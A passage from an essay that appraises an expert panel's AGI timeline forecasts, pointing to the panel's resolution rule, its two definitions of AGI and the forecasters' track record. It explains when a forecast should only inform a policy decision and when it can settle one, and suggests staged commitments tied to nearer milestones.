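The resolution rule is the easiest fault for the institute to fix. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it has, but the panel is a three-year project, and it isn't clear who would vote in 2047. The institute's post also defines the milestone in two ways. A footnote describes it as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

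The forecasters' track record is the harder problem. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, most of the panel's superforecasters earned the title in the original geopolitical tournament, where questions stayed open for months. Their scored forecasts about AI cover a few years at most, and many were too low. This is a weak reason to suspect that the 2047 forecast for AGI is too late. It is weak because forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy have not erred in the same direction, and the institute's definition of AGI depends on real jobs.

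The three-year gap between the groups is small compared with the 26-year range, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they read the same benchmarks and news. Readers should also read the full report, not just the summary. Good Judgment complained that the institute's blog post on an earlier round made superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did.

### Informing a decision and settling one

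A forecast informs a decision if it is one consideration among several and the decision would still make sense if the forecast were wrong. It settles a decision if someone would have chosen differently without it. To inform a decision, a forecast needs a clear question, a record of who answered and how the organisers combined the answers, and the full spread of opinion. The panel's AGI forecast meets that standard. For example, a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 is enough reason for a labor ministry to pay a few people to study what such systems would do to office work, and a 10% chance would be too. The ministry doesn't need to know whether the right date is 2045 or 2060.

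If the same ministry put off all preparation until the 2040s because the median forecast is 2050, it would be using the forecast to settle the decision. So would a government that halted AI development because the median expert in 2022 put the risk of extinction at 3%. For such decisions, a forecast should meet all six requirements, with enough independent questions to show that the method beats a good alternative. If it can't, as with any question that resolves in 2050 or 2100, the case for a decision has to rest on arguments that people can examine and on the harm from being wrong in either direction.

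Officials can also decide in stages, so that fewer decisions depend on a distant date. For example, the panel's forecasts of when an AI model will be able to complete eight-hour software tasks should resolve much sooner than its AGI forecast, using a published measure. A government could write down now what it will do if a model can complete such tasks by the end of 2028, and what it will stop doing if none can by 2032.
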